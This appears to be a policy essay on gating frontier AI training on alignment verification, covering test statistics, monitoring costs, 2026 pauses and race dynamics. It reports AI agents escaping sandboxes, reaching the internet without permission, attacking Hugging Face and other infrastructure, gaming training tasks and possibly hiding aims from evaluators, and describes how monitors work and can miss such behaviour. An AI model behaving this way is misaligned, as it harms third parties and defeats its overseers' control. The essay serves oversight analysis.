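Four weeks may be enough to check a model that passes without trouble, but one that behaves strangely takes longer, because somebody has to work out why, fix the cause and test again. Training can advance a long way in that time, as one of OpenAI's models did in its first week.

### From the first test to outside review

Verification starts with building the tests. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra had a perfect score on an existing benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts tried the model against a well-defended browser and operating system. Settling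 the question took about three and a half weeks, until 1 September, even though the Critical capability level has a written definition. Adequate alignment has no such definition. AI models can write test tasks quickly, but people still have to decide whether the tasks measure the right thing.

Running the tests is the easiest part of verification to speed up, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Long tasks are the exception. If a failure tends to appear in the third week of continuous work, the test takes three weeks no matter how many computers the developer has.

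Investigating anomalies depends much more on human judgement. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for answers to a hacking test. OpenAI connected the attack to them on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity on its network.

About eight weeks earlier, in late May, an internal team had noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to the message board. Those on call decided to let the evaluation continue. More computers would not have changed that decision, though wider monitoring might have prevented the attack. OpenAI later found that its current system for monitoring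 chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

Finding out why a model misbehaved can take longer than finding out what it did. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during evaluations. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) described the company's alignment assessment as unfinished. Anthropic had not established how far the models realised they had reached the real internet, or whether they had knowingly ignored the signs.

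Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks were part of the cause. To test this, its researchers trained a separate model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In cybersecurity simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' infrastructure. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. More computing power can shorten such an experiment, but researchers first need a plausible explanation to test.

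Repair can be quick if someone notices the problem early. In February, Anthropic saw Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even in tasks that never mentioned one. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments responsible and continued from an earlier version. AI labour can help with repairs, as the automated alignment researchers did with failures that people had already defined. But a fault that runs through the whole training process takes longer to remove than a single unwanted behaviour.

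Developers then have to retest. After OpenAI's internal software registry broke down in early July, the security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the registry and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. A retest that only checked whether the original route was closed would have missed this. Retraining the model can also damage behaviour that was good before, so developers have to repeat tests the old version passed, although they can automate most of that work.

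How long an outside review takes depends mainly on its scope and the reviewers' access. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, while METR spent about eleven weeks examining the pace of research at Anthropic. AI tools can help reviewers search records, but reviewers also need time to ask for evidence the developer did not think to provide.

### What the pauses of 2026 were for

OpenAI and Anthropic both held up parts of their training in 2026, mostly for better security.

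| Date in 2026 | What the developer held up | Duration | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Changes to Anthropic's training environments | About a month | Removing flaws that encouraged cheating |
| Between 20 July and 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Security and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Under six weeks after the July discovery | Evidence of alignment, and security |
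| August | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Monitoring and containment |
| 20 September to 1 October | One OpenAI training run, then all training of its most capable models | 11 days in total | Closing a network gap and testing the repair |

OpenAI's hold on its largest run came closest to the verification rule. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI explained that the run would wait while smaller training runs and evaluations established "more evidence of alignment". But when OpenAI reported that it had restarted the run on 28 August, it emphasized instead that new safety and security requirements were in place, and it described the higher bar as one for the training environment. It published some of Astra's alignment results in the same post but did not identify them as the condition for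 restarting. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what alignment evidence OpenAI had been waiting for, or whether it obtained that evidence.

The two-week pause was more clearly about security. OpenAI used it to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring, although it also tightened its alignment training and thresholds.

Anthropic used its August pause to build a classifier that detects attempts to escape a training environment, and designed it so that training would not encourage models to evade it. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of the month, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review.

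Anthropic's April freeze had more to do with alignment, because the company has found that flawed training environments contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. It flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and reinstated them only after fixing them. This improved the training of later models but did not establish that existing ones were aligned. The freeze was also narrower than a halt to training, because it applied to changes to the environments.

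OpenAI's September pause followed a containment failure. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the company's safety case for the run had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI committed to waiting until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of agents then tried to break out and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

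OpenAI did not resume training the model that had got round the restriction, even though the scoring system had already correctly penalised that behaviour. The decision was a judgement about the model as well as the network. It also meant that OpenAI did not have to find out whether further training could make the model trustworthy.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued after the summer pause that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars. She distinguished this from a fixed delay, so by her standard the condition for restarting matters more than the number of days. Neither company announced that it had restarted training because it had shown a generation to be aligned, so the lengths of these pauses mostly indicate how long security work takes. *OpenAI pauses training of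 latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, so there will probably be more pauses to study.

### The model in training since 28 August

OpenAI disclosed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August. It reported "unprecedented performance" on its benchmarks and said that training was continuing. It also described the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release five days earlier.

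On 1 September, four days into this training, OpenAI set agents running on the model to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for the motion of a fluid can break down. A group of about 10,000 agents working at the same time reached OpenAI's solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

During those 88 hours, OpenAI moved the agents to a further-trained version of the model. An alignment test started on 1 September would therefore have covered a version that was no longer in use when the work ended. A certifier has to test a fixed version of the model, and then either stop training or check how much the model has changed with later training.

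The agents worked under monitoring and isolation, with a stored copy of the internet, so OpenAI did not have to rely on alignment alone. OpenAI did not say whether "training since 28 August" refers to the large reinforcement-learning run it restarted that day. If it does, as the date suggests, the model had already been pretrained, and four days would be the time reinforcement learning took to produce a very capable system from an existing one. Building that system from nothing would have taken much longer.

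Even so, the verification rule would have applied when the new run began on 28 August, because that run was a step beyond Astra. OpenAI had announced its first worrying results on Astra's hacking ability three weeks earlier. It published its conclusion about that ability four days into the new run, and Astra's system card two days later. The company may have finished its main alignment tests by 28 August, but outsiders could not examine them before the new training started.

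Developers once waited longer, at least before release. According to the newsletter *OpenAI paces the frontier*, OpenAI delayed GPT-4's release by seven months to test its alignment. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a developer that waited seven months before each advance would now forgo several generations of models.

### How many clean tests are enough

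Some of the time that verification takes comes from the 3/*n* limit on what *n* clean tests can show. The limit follows from a short calculation. If a model fails with probability *p* on each test, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

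The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

OpenAI replayed about 54,000 tasks with Astra, and its monitor never flagged behaviour that was part of a broader misaligned plan. At best, this supports an upper bound of about one in 18,000 on the rate of such behaviour. If the monitor catches only half of such cases, the bound weakens to one in 9,000. This calculation does not apply to the less severe failures in the same tests, because the monitor flagged some of those.

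Agents exchanged 4.9 million messages during the mathematics effort in September. If each message carried a one in 18,000 risk of serious failure, we would expect about 270 such failures in a few days. A message is not the same as a replayed task, and Astra's true rate may be far below the bound. But tests on this scale cannot rule out a rate that would be unacceptable when thousands of agents are working.

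Computing power helps a lot if the tests are short. With 10,000 agents running at once, three million half-hour tests would take a little over six days. If each test took a week, the same number would take almost six years. Short tests also have to be independent and realistic, so OpenAI would need about 55 times as many distinct tasks as it replayed.

If the model fails once in *n* tests, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs more tests to reach the same bound. If the developer then retrains the model to remove the fault, the result is a different model, and strictly speaking the count of clean tests starts again from zero.

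In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined this problem for systems such as flight controls, where the target can be one failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. They also rejected a common workaround, having separate teams write several versions of a program in the hope that the versions will not all fail together. The calculated reliability then depends on the versions failing independently, which testing cannot establish either. Multiplying the miss rates of several AI monitors raises the same difficulty, because it assumes that their misses are independent.

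Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. If a system has run for time *t* without failing, and we know almost nothing else about it, then

> chance of running for a further time *s* without failing ≈ *t* / (*t* + *s*).

Judging only by its record, a system that has worked for a month has about an even chance of working for another month, and about a 10% chance of working for another nine. When the reliability target is extremely high, other evidence, such as a good development process, probably cannot make up for such a short record.

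Both papers concern programs that fail when they happen to receive an input they cannot handle. A scheming model could choose when to fail, so a record without failures would be weaker evidence that it is reliable. But researchers can sometimes learn from a model's reasoning or internal activity why it behaves well, which would be a reason to expect greater reliability than the formula predicts. A certifier who wants a very low failure rate on long tasks will need such evidence, because no developer can wait for enough failure-free runs.

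### What monitoring costs

A developer can rely less on advance testing by monitoring models as they work. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models use for the work it monitors. The proportion varies substantially between workloads.

Small detectors scan the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any readable reasoning and the whole session. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

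If the monitors run on the same computers as the agents, 100 hours of agents' work takes about 120. If a ten-week training run spends half its time on inference, monitoring would add only about one week, half the length of OpenAI's summer pause. A developer with spare computers could avoid even that delay by paying to use more of them, though the extra 20% would be a substantial expense.

People's time is harder to buy. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something suspicious. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In September, staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Business Standard reports that this caused confusion about whether it should stop at all. Staff eventually had to end it by hand.

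People also cannot read much of what the agents write. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 4.9 million messages in the mathematics effort would need almost seven working years. If automated monitors passed only one message in 2,000 to human reviewers, about 2,450 would remain. If each took half an hour to investigate, ten people would need about three weeks to get through them, although the effort itself lasted a few days.

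### Whether AI labour will shorten verification as much as training

OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, and argues that this will let monitoring, alignment and security keep up with capability. The argument is believable for security, because an escape attempt either succeeds or fails, and because in September OpenAI's agents found flaws quickly enough for training to resume within days.

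OpenAI's mathematics result shows that checking can be fast when the standard is exact. GPT-6 Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and completed the verification in another 17 hours, about a fifth of the time the agents had needed to find the proof. Nobody has to trust Astra's judgement about whether the steps follow, because the checking program would reject a step that didn't. Alignment has no equivalent of Lean, so when one model reports that another's behaviour was harmless, someone still has to decide whether to believe it.

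Verification can fall behind, as it did at Anthropic in the spring. The company was producing training environments faster than ever, and people had to judge the problems that its automated reviews flagged. Flaws accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them, and the company had to stop making changes for a month. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in June. Because human judgement is unreliable as well as slow, AI assistance could improve verification even where it saves little time.

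Suppose a generation takes 20 weeks to develop and ten weeks to verify. Four of the ten weeks of verification are long test runs and human decisions that AI cannot shorten, and AI speeds up everything else by the same factor.

| Speed-up from AI | Weeks of development | Weeks of verification | Verification as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 2 times | 10 | 7 | 41% |
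| 5 times | 4 | 5.2 | 57% |
| 10 times | 2 | 4.6 | 70% |

With a twofold speed-up, close to what METR measured at Anthropic, verification takes a somewhat larger share of the time but remains manageable. With a tenfold speed-up, verification takes more than twice as long as development, and a developer would face much more pressure to cut it short. The whole cycle would still be about four and a half times faster than before.

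Development may also have parts that AI cannot shorten, since a training run needs a certain amount of computation. If four of the 20 weeks of development were also fixed, a tenfold speed-up of the rest would cut development to 5.6 weeks, and verification would take about 45% of the total. So the claim that AI will speed up both equally could be roughly true, but only if computing power limits training about as much as long tests and human judgement limit verification. At least one stage of training already seems to be very fast, judging by the model that began training on 28 August.

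Even without help from AI, developers can shorten the wait by building tests, agreeing on what access outside reviewers will have, and training monitoring staff before a model is finished. Then only work that needs the finished model, such as watching it through several weeks of ordinary use, has to delay the next one.

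## Whether the rule gives a steady pace or an indefinite halt

Even quick verification can hold development up for years if models keep failing it, because the developer has to repair a failed model and verify it again. If *p* is the chance of passing at each attempt, then on average

> time per generation = training + verification / *p* + repair × (1/*p* − 1).

If each verification attempt has a chance *p* of passing, the developer needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and every attempt except the last is followed by a repair. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 8 weeks, each verification 6 and each repair 4. With a 50% chance of passing, the average is two verifications and one repair, so a generation takes 8 + 12 + 4 = 24 weeks. With a 10% chance, it takes 8 + 60 + 36 = 104 weeks, or two years.

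| Chance of passing | Average verifications | Average repairs | Weeks per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| 25% | 4 | 3 | 44 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 104 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 1,004 |

When the chance of passing is low, raising it saves more time than speeding up verification. At a 10% chance, halving the length of each verification cuts the total to 74 weeks, while doubling the chance of passing cuts it to 54. A developer can improve its chances by aligning its models better, but it could also do so by persuading the certifier to lower its standard.

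The time each generation takes would also vary widely around these averages. At a 10% chance of passing, about one generation in ten would take more than four years.

In the model, every pass is correct, which is too generous. Suppose no repair removes the real fault, but each verification has a 5% chance of missing it. A misaligned AI would still pass after 20 attempts on average, or about four years, and the next capability advance would go ahead. A certifier should therefore be more suspicious of a pass that follows many failures than of one on the first attempt, and should change the tests between attempts.

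### Three courses over several generations

The time per generation may change. In each row of the table, the first generation takes 24 weeks. In the first row, checking and repair take 20% less time with each generation. In the second, they take 50% more. In the third, they take the same time, but the chance of passing starts at 50% and falls by ten percentage points with each generation until it reaches zero.

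| Weeks for generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking gets faster | 24 | 21 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| Checking gets slower | 24 | 32 | 44 | 62 | 89 | 130 |
| Chance of passing falls to zero | 24 | 29 | 37 | 54 | 104 | never |

If checking gets faster, the time per generation approaches the 8 weeks of training, and the rule delays developers very little. If checking gets slower at this rate, the tenth generation takes about 12 years. That would feel like a halt, although the verification of each generation does eventually finish.

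Only the third course ends in a stall, in which the gate stays shut and no foreseeable evidence would open it. For a long time, the third course is hard to tell apart from the second. The first five generations take nearly five years on either course, and the third course is faster up to the fourth generation.

Repeated failures to pass verification are some evidence that the halt will be indefinite. Suppose reviewers start with a 10% estimate that no attempt will ever pass, and otherwise expect each attempt to succeed half the time. After five failures, they should raise that estimate to 78%. But if they had expected each attempt to succeed only 10% of the time, five failures would raise it to just 16%, and it would take about 21 failures, over roughly four years, to reach 50%. Reviewers can learn more by asking what evidence is still missing, who is producing it and when they expect to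 have it.

Whether the rule is more likely to give a steady pace or an indefinite halt depends on why models fail. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. If most failures come from careless training tasks and weak monitoring, repairs should work and the chance of passing verification should stay high. Anthropic found that flawed training environments cause a disproportionate share of misbehaviour, which gives this view some support.

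Christiano is more pessimistic in his 2026 Hinton Lectures. According to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and none of the available fixes can yet be relied on. If repairs usually lead to cleverer cheating, later attempts at verification will either fail or pass for the wrong reason.

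The closest thing to a real example is OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and release GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. The first model failed and the second passed a release standard that OpenAI set for itself. This shows that such a standard can delay a model without causing a stall, but it is little evidence of how likely models are to pass a stricter one.

### Four ways the gate can stay shut

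Development can stall under this rule because the model is misaligned and nobody can fix it, or because the model may be aligned but nobody can show that it is. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, makes a similar distinction between safety progress, the ability to develop new capabilities safely, and risk evaluation, the ability to track how dangerous they are. Better alignment training won't help a developer whose problem is a lack of convincing evidence that its model is aligned.

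*No available test gives enough confidence.* The model passes every test, but the rule still blocks the next advance. A certifier who starts with a 20% suspicion of misalignment and wants to get below 1% needs tests that catch more than 96% of misaligned models, and nobody knows of any that do. On the same assumptions, a certifier who would accept 10% needs tests that catch only about 58%. That may be achievable, but a one-in-ten chance of misalignment is a poor basis for letting a model help build its successor. At present, a strict numerical standard would probably cause a stall, while a loose one might not.

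Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, predicted a stall of this kind. The main worry is that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination, and he knew of no way to strictly prove that it was not doing so. He doubted that developers could meet such a standard within decades, or perhaps even centuries, without a breakthrough in interpretability. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Models have since become more aware of when they are being evaluated, which strengthens his argument about evidence. However, the argument applies fully only if the certifier requires proof, and a certifier can accept weaker evidence.

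*Developers cannot aim at an undefined standard.* Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. If Anthropic has not settled what would satisfy it, the delay could end in January or last all year. OpenAI's September pause had a clearer end condition, because a team can test in a few days whether the agents can get out, but no equivalent test exists yet for alignment.

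An undefined standard does not always lead to a halt. If the developer judges its own evidence, commercial pressure will tend to make it approve the next advance. A stall is more likely when the certifier is an outside body that worries about being blamed.

*The certifier has no reason to approve.* If an approved model does serious harm, everyone will know who approved it. The harm from holding back an aligned model is mostly delayed benefits, which few people will trace to the decision. In the limit *D* / (*L* + *D*) on the acceptable chance of misalignment, *D* is the harm from a false stop. A certifier who bears none of that harm will act as though *D* were zero, which makes the limit zero.

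Barnett's example is nuclear power in the United States, where companies can legally build new plants but capacity has been essentially flat since 1990. He attributes this partly to regulators' ability to keep tightening their requirements without an obvious limit. He also warns that people with other motives, such as protecting jobs, may work to keep a halt on AI in place.

His wider record of moratoriums is mixed. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research fairly quickly, and the 2014 US pause on gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) also ended. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty, and bans on human cloning have lasted. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, announced in 2011, turned into a complete phase-out. In several of the lasting cases, governments had decided they did not want the technology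 and were not waiting for evidence that it was safe. American nuclear licensing is closer to the verification rule because a route to approval existed and few projects completed it.

Pachocki thinks researchers may need more powerful AI to develop a theory of generalisation. If he is right, and a certifier required that theory before allowing more powerful AI, neither could be developed first.

### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

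Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, makes the fullest argument that a halt would hold back alignment research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they observe how it fails, fix it and repeat. A halt would force alignment researchers to keep testing their ideas on models they can already align fairly well.

Belrose expects a halt to bring back the conditions that existed before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments, and Belrose thinks most of the results aged badly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that led much of the theoretical work, has admitted that its efforts failed. Belrose expects that during a halt, plausible mistakes would become accepted doctrine because no experiment could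 refute them. Regulators also could not easily permit alignment research while stopping capability research, since the same techniques often advance both. Training on human feedback, for example, made models both better behaved and more useful.

The historical comparison is weaker now than it was in 2023, when researchers had GPT-4 to study. They now have models that have broken out of test environments, attacked companies and disguised what they were doing, along with detailed records of how it happened. If capability stopped advancing tomorrow, alignment researchers would still have plenty to study, but they would probably learn less each year as they worked through the most informative failures. The argument therefore becomes stronger the longer a halt lasts.

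Belrose was also arguing against a fixed ceiling, whereas the verification rule raises the ceiling each time a generation passes verification. Belrose wants each system to be only modestly more powerful than the last, so that well-tested AIs from one generation can help align the next. The reasoning behind the rule is very similar.

The same essay is optimistic about alignment. Because developers can read and change everything inside a neural network, Belrose thought training would almost surely make a secret plan to harm people less likely. If that is right, models should usually deserve to pass, and the danger is that a strict certifier will refuse them anyway. Christiano's evidence that penalties can teach models to hide things better counts against this optimism.

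The rule defeats itself only if evidence about generation *n* depends on having generation *n*+1. Many failures will appear only in the stronger model, but the certifier can judge the weaker one without seeing them. The dependence would arise if the certifier demanded a theory that current AI cannot help produce, or if only a more capable monitor could understand what generation *n* is doing. The second possibility will become more pressing as models' work gets harder for people to follow.

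Belrose also objects that capability might leap when a long halt ends. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a given sum buys doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would rise 16-fold over a ten-year halt, and developers could use the whole increase at once when the halt ended. Barnett adds that fear of such a leap could persuade governments to extend the halt, which would make the eventual leap larger.

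The limit *Δ* on each step removes much of this danger, because a developer that had waited ten years at a closed gate could still advance by only one increment. But if training takes 8 weeks now, 16 times the computing power could in principle cut it to half a week. The developer would then reach the next gate almost immediately and press the certifier for another decision.

### Who would accept an indefinite halt

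Some people think an indefinite halt would be the right outcome. Barnett notes that Yudkowsky has called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building superintelligence with current methods and understanding would go catastrophically wrong. On this view, if nobody can show that a generation is aligned, the certifier should not allow the next one, however long the halt lasts.

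This position deserves more respect than it usually gets. Carlsmith argues that opponents of restraint must either deny that there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down, or accept that their plan for those scenarios amounts to dying. A rule that could never produce a long halt would be useless in those scenarios.

Supporters of a halt still need to explain how it would end. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to enhance human intelligence until people could solve alignment, which avoids relying on stronger AI. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade. Copying human minds into computers might eventually be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. He thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and doubts it is possible anyway, because restraint in practice has too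 many gaps to last.

Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible in order to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing. So he wants a much longer delay than the developers do, but not necessarily an indefinite one.

A temporary halt might become permanent for financial reasons. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum and would be hard to restart once they lost interest. It also considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die. The financial argument is stronger against a general ban than against the verification rule, which lets developers keep selling their existing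 models. But even with that revenue, investors might not fund a training run without knowing whether it would be allowed.

Carlsmith would adjust the standard to account for the downsides of waiting. He criticises advocates who favour restraint even when the risk is 1% or less, without asking how fast it is falling. His approach prevents a permanent stall because it allows development to proceed once waiting no longer reduces the risk enough to justify the delay. People who accept an indefinite halt would object that development could then proceed with a model nobody has verified.

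Both sides would wait while alignment research is going well. They disagree only when research has stopped producing results and the remaining risk is still large. Someone who expects an eventual breakthrough, or who gives great weight to future generations, will then want to wait longer than someone who thinks the research has reached its limit.

Christiano's proposal has a condition for ending the slowdown that is easier to meet. He would probably slow development now, until developers and governments have the security, institutions and risk management to slow it sharply later. People know how to build these, even if it takes years. Having them in place could end a general slowdown, but it would not show that any model was aligned, which the verification rule requires.

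### Remedies, and which of them change the rule

| Remedy | Cause of stall it addresses | Is it still the verification rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the criteria before training | Undefined standard, and partly a reluctant certifier | Yes |
| Allow the next model for study only | Research needs a stronger model | Only the weaker form, which holds back use |
| Review the gate on a set date | Reluctant certifier | Yes, unless the gate opens by default |
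| Relax the standard as waiting grows costlier | Unreachable confidence | No |
| Make opponents show that the model is dangerous | Any of the four | No |

Fixing the criteria in advance is the easiest of these to recommend. Before the developer trains the model, the certifier would publish the level of confidence it requires, the kinds of evidence it will count and the rules for retesting. It could add tests later, since models learn to recognise old ones, but it could raise the required confidence only by publicly reopening the criteria. This would limit the gradual tightening that Barnett describes.

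Written criteria can still be impossible to meet, so the certifier should try them out first, for example on an old model too weak to deceive anyone. If even that model could not pass, the criteria are measuring the limits of the tests, and better alignment training will not help.

Limited research access would let a developer train generation *n*+1 inside strong containment and study it, without using it to build anything else. This solves the circular problem of needing the forbidden model for verification. It also gives up the strict form of the rule, because the developer can train the model before verification is complete and only has to wait to use it. The developer then depends on containment when it knows least about the model. The breakouts of 2026 are a reason to train few such models and keep the steps between them small.

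Anthropic already has a mild version of this rule. According to Freedom Bunker, the company waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on its successors, but exempts safety work. That exemption is risky if it lets the new model do the safety work itself, because a misaligned model could do the most lasting damage there. Exempting research that studies the model would make much more sense.

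Reviews on set dates would force the certifier to explain why the gate was still closed. At each review, it would identify the missing evidence, report whether anyone had made progress towards it since the last one, and give a forecast. The rule itself would not change, because the gate would stay shut until the certifier approved. If the gate instead opened automatically on a set date, the rule would become a fixed pause. Amodei's proposed law works this way, with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that a qualified agency could extend. Even a set date does not guarantee that a pause will end, as Germany's three-month moratorium showed.

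Shifting the burden of proof would end almost any stall, because after some period the developer could proceed unless somebody showed that the model was misaligned. Amodei's position leans this way. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A developer following that principle continues until it finds a reason to stop, much as it would under a capability threshold. Missing evidence would then count in the model's favour, and a model that recognised when it was being tested and hid its aims would leave little evidence. Requiring the certifier to give reasons for each refusal is reasonable, provided that "the developer has not shown enough" remains an acceptable reason.

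## What happens when some developers gate and others do not

A certifier can hold back only the developers under its authority. If one company gates its advances and its rivals do not, the rivals keep building more capable models while it waits for verification.

### Spending a lead

Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer that is ahead slows down to work on safety without falling behind. The size of the lead limits how long this can last. Suppose a developer is 26 weeks ahead, trains each generation as fast as its nearest rival, and adds six weeks of verification that the rival skips. After four generations its lead is down to two weeks, and during the fifth it falls behind. This assumes every model passes on the first attempt. If models pass only half the time, and verification and repair take as long as in the earlier example, the gate adds 16 weeks per generation on average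 and the lead runs out during the second generation.

A developer that uses up its lead waiting for verification can't easily rebuild it, because getting further ahead means racing. If everyone races, even in the hope of gaining time for verification later, nobody may gain much of a lead. A developer also may not know how long its lead is, because rivals often use new models internally for months before releasing them.

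A developer that drops out of the race slows down or stops even though others will overtake it. Carlsmith gives several reasons for doing so. The developer may think the risk of going on is too high, or refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if somebody else is going to. It may hope to relieve some of the pressure on others, or want to follow the policy it would like everyone in its position to follow. It can also put more of its resources into safety research and share the results. But the companies still racing will go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

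A developer that follows the verification rule alone first uses up its lead and, if verification takes long enough, eventually drops out of the competition. It should decide in advance whether it would accept that outcome.

### When mutual restraint is stable

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer to slow down together.

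A stag hunt gives more reason for hope. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and hares otherwise. Both outcomes are stable, so which one they reach depends largely on what each hunter expects the other to do.

Carlsmith argues that AI development may resemble a stag hunt, because a catastrophe would also badly harm the winner. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. Country A expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds first and 60% if Country B does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between what A and B would each create.

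Carlsmith doesn't put values on these outcomes, so the table below assumes some. A values extinction at 0 and a world led by A at 1. It values a world in between at the average of its values for an A-led and a B-led world. The table also assumes that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

| What the countries do | Value to A if a B-led world is worth 0.5 | Value to A if a B-led world is worth 0 |
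|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Only A rushes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Only B rushes | 0.2 | 0 |

In the middle column, A should hold back if B does (0.675 against 0.5) and rush if B rushes (0.35 against 0.2). If B sees things the same way, but with its own project as the safer one, the game is a stag hunt. In the right-hand column, A considers a world led by B as bad as extinction, so it should rush whatever B does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes when the value A places on a B-led world falls to about 0.11. Mutual restraint is therefore possible even if A strongly dislikes the prospect of B leading, but not if A believes that losing the race is nearly as bad as extinction.

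Even in the stag hunt, with the values in the middle column, holding back is the better choice for A only if A thinks there is at least a 46% chance that B will hold back too. Carlsmith warns that these expectations can be self-fulfilling. If each country announces that the other will obviously race, both probably will.

Waiting also has to reduce the chance of extinction to below about 33% for mutual restraint to be worth more to A than rushing alone. If waiting reduced it only to 40%, mutual restraint would be worth 0.45 to A, and rushing alone would again be worth 0.5. A long stall in alignment research could therefore undermine an agreement even if both rivals had been keeping it.

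The incentives can also be better than in a stag hunt. Suppose both countries build superintelligence when both rush, and either system could independently cause extinction. The chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. With the middle column's values, rushing is then worth 0.15 to A and holding back is worth 0.2, so A should hold back even if B rushes.

But a country that doesn't believe in the danger, unlike either hunter, would rather rush alone than have both sides hold back. If it puts the chance of extinction at 5% whoever builds first, rushing alone is worth 0.95 to it and mutual restraint at most 0.75. Carlsmith points out that such a country might not even want an agreement. Evidence about alignment could therefore help keep rivals restrained, if they believe it.

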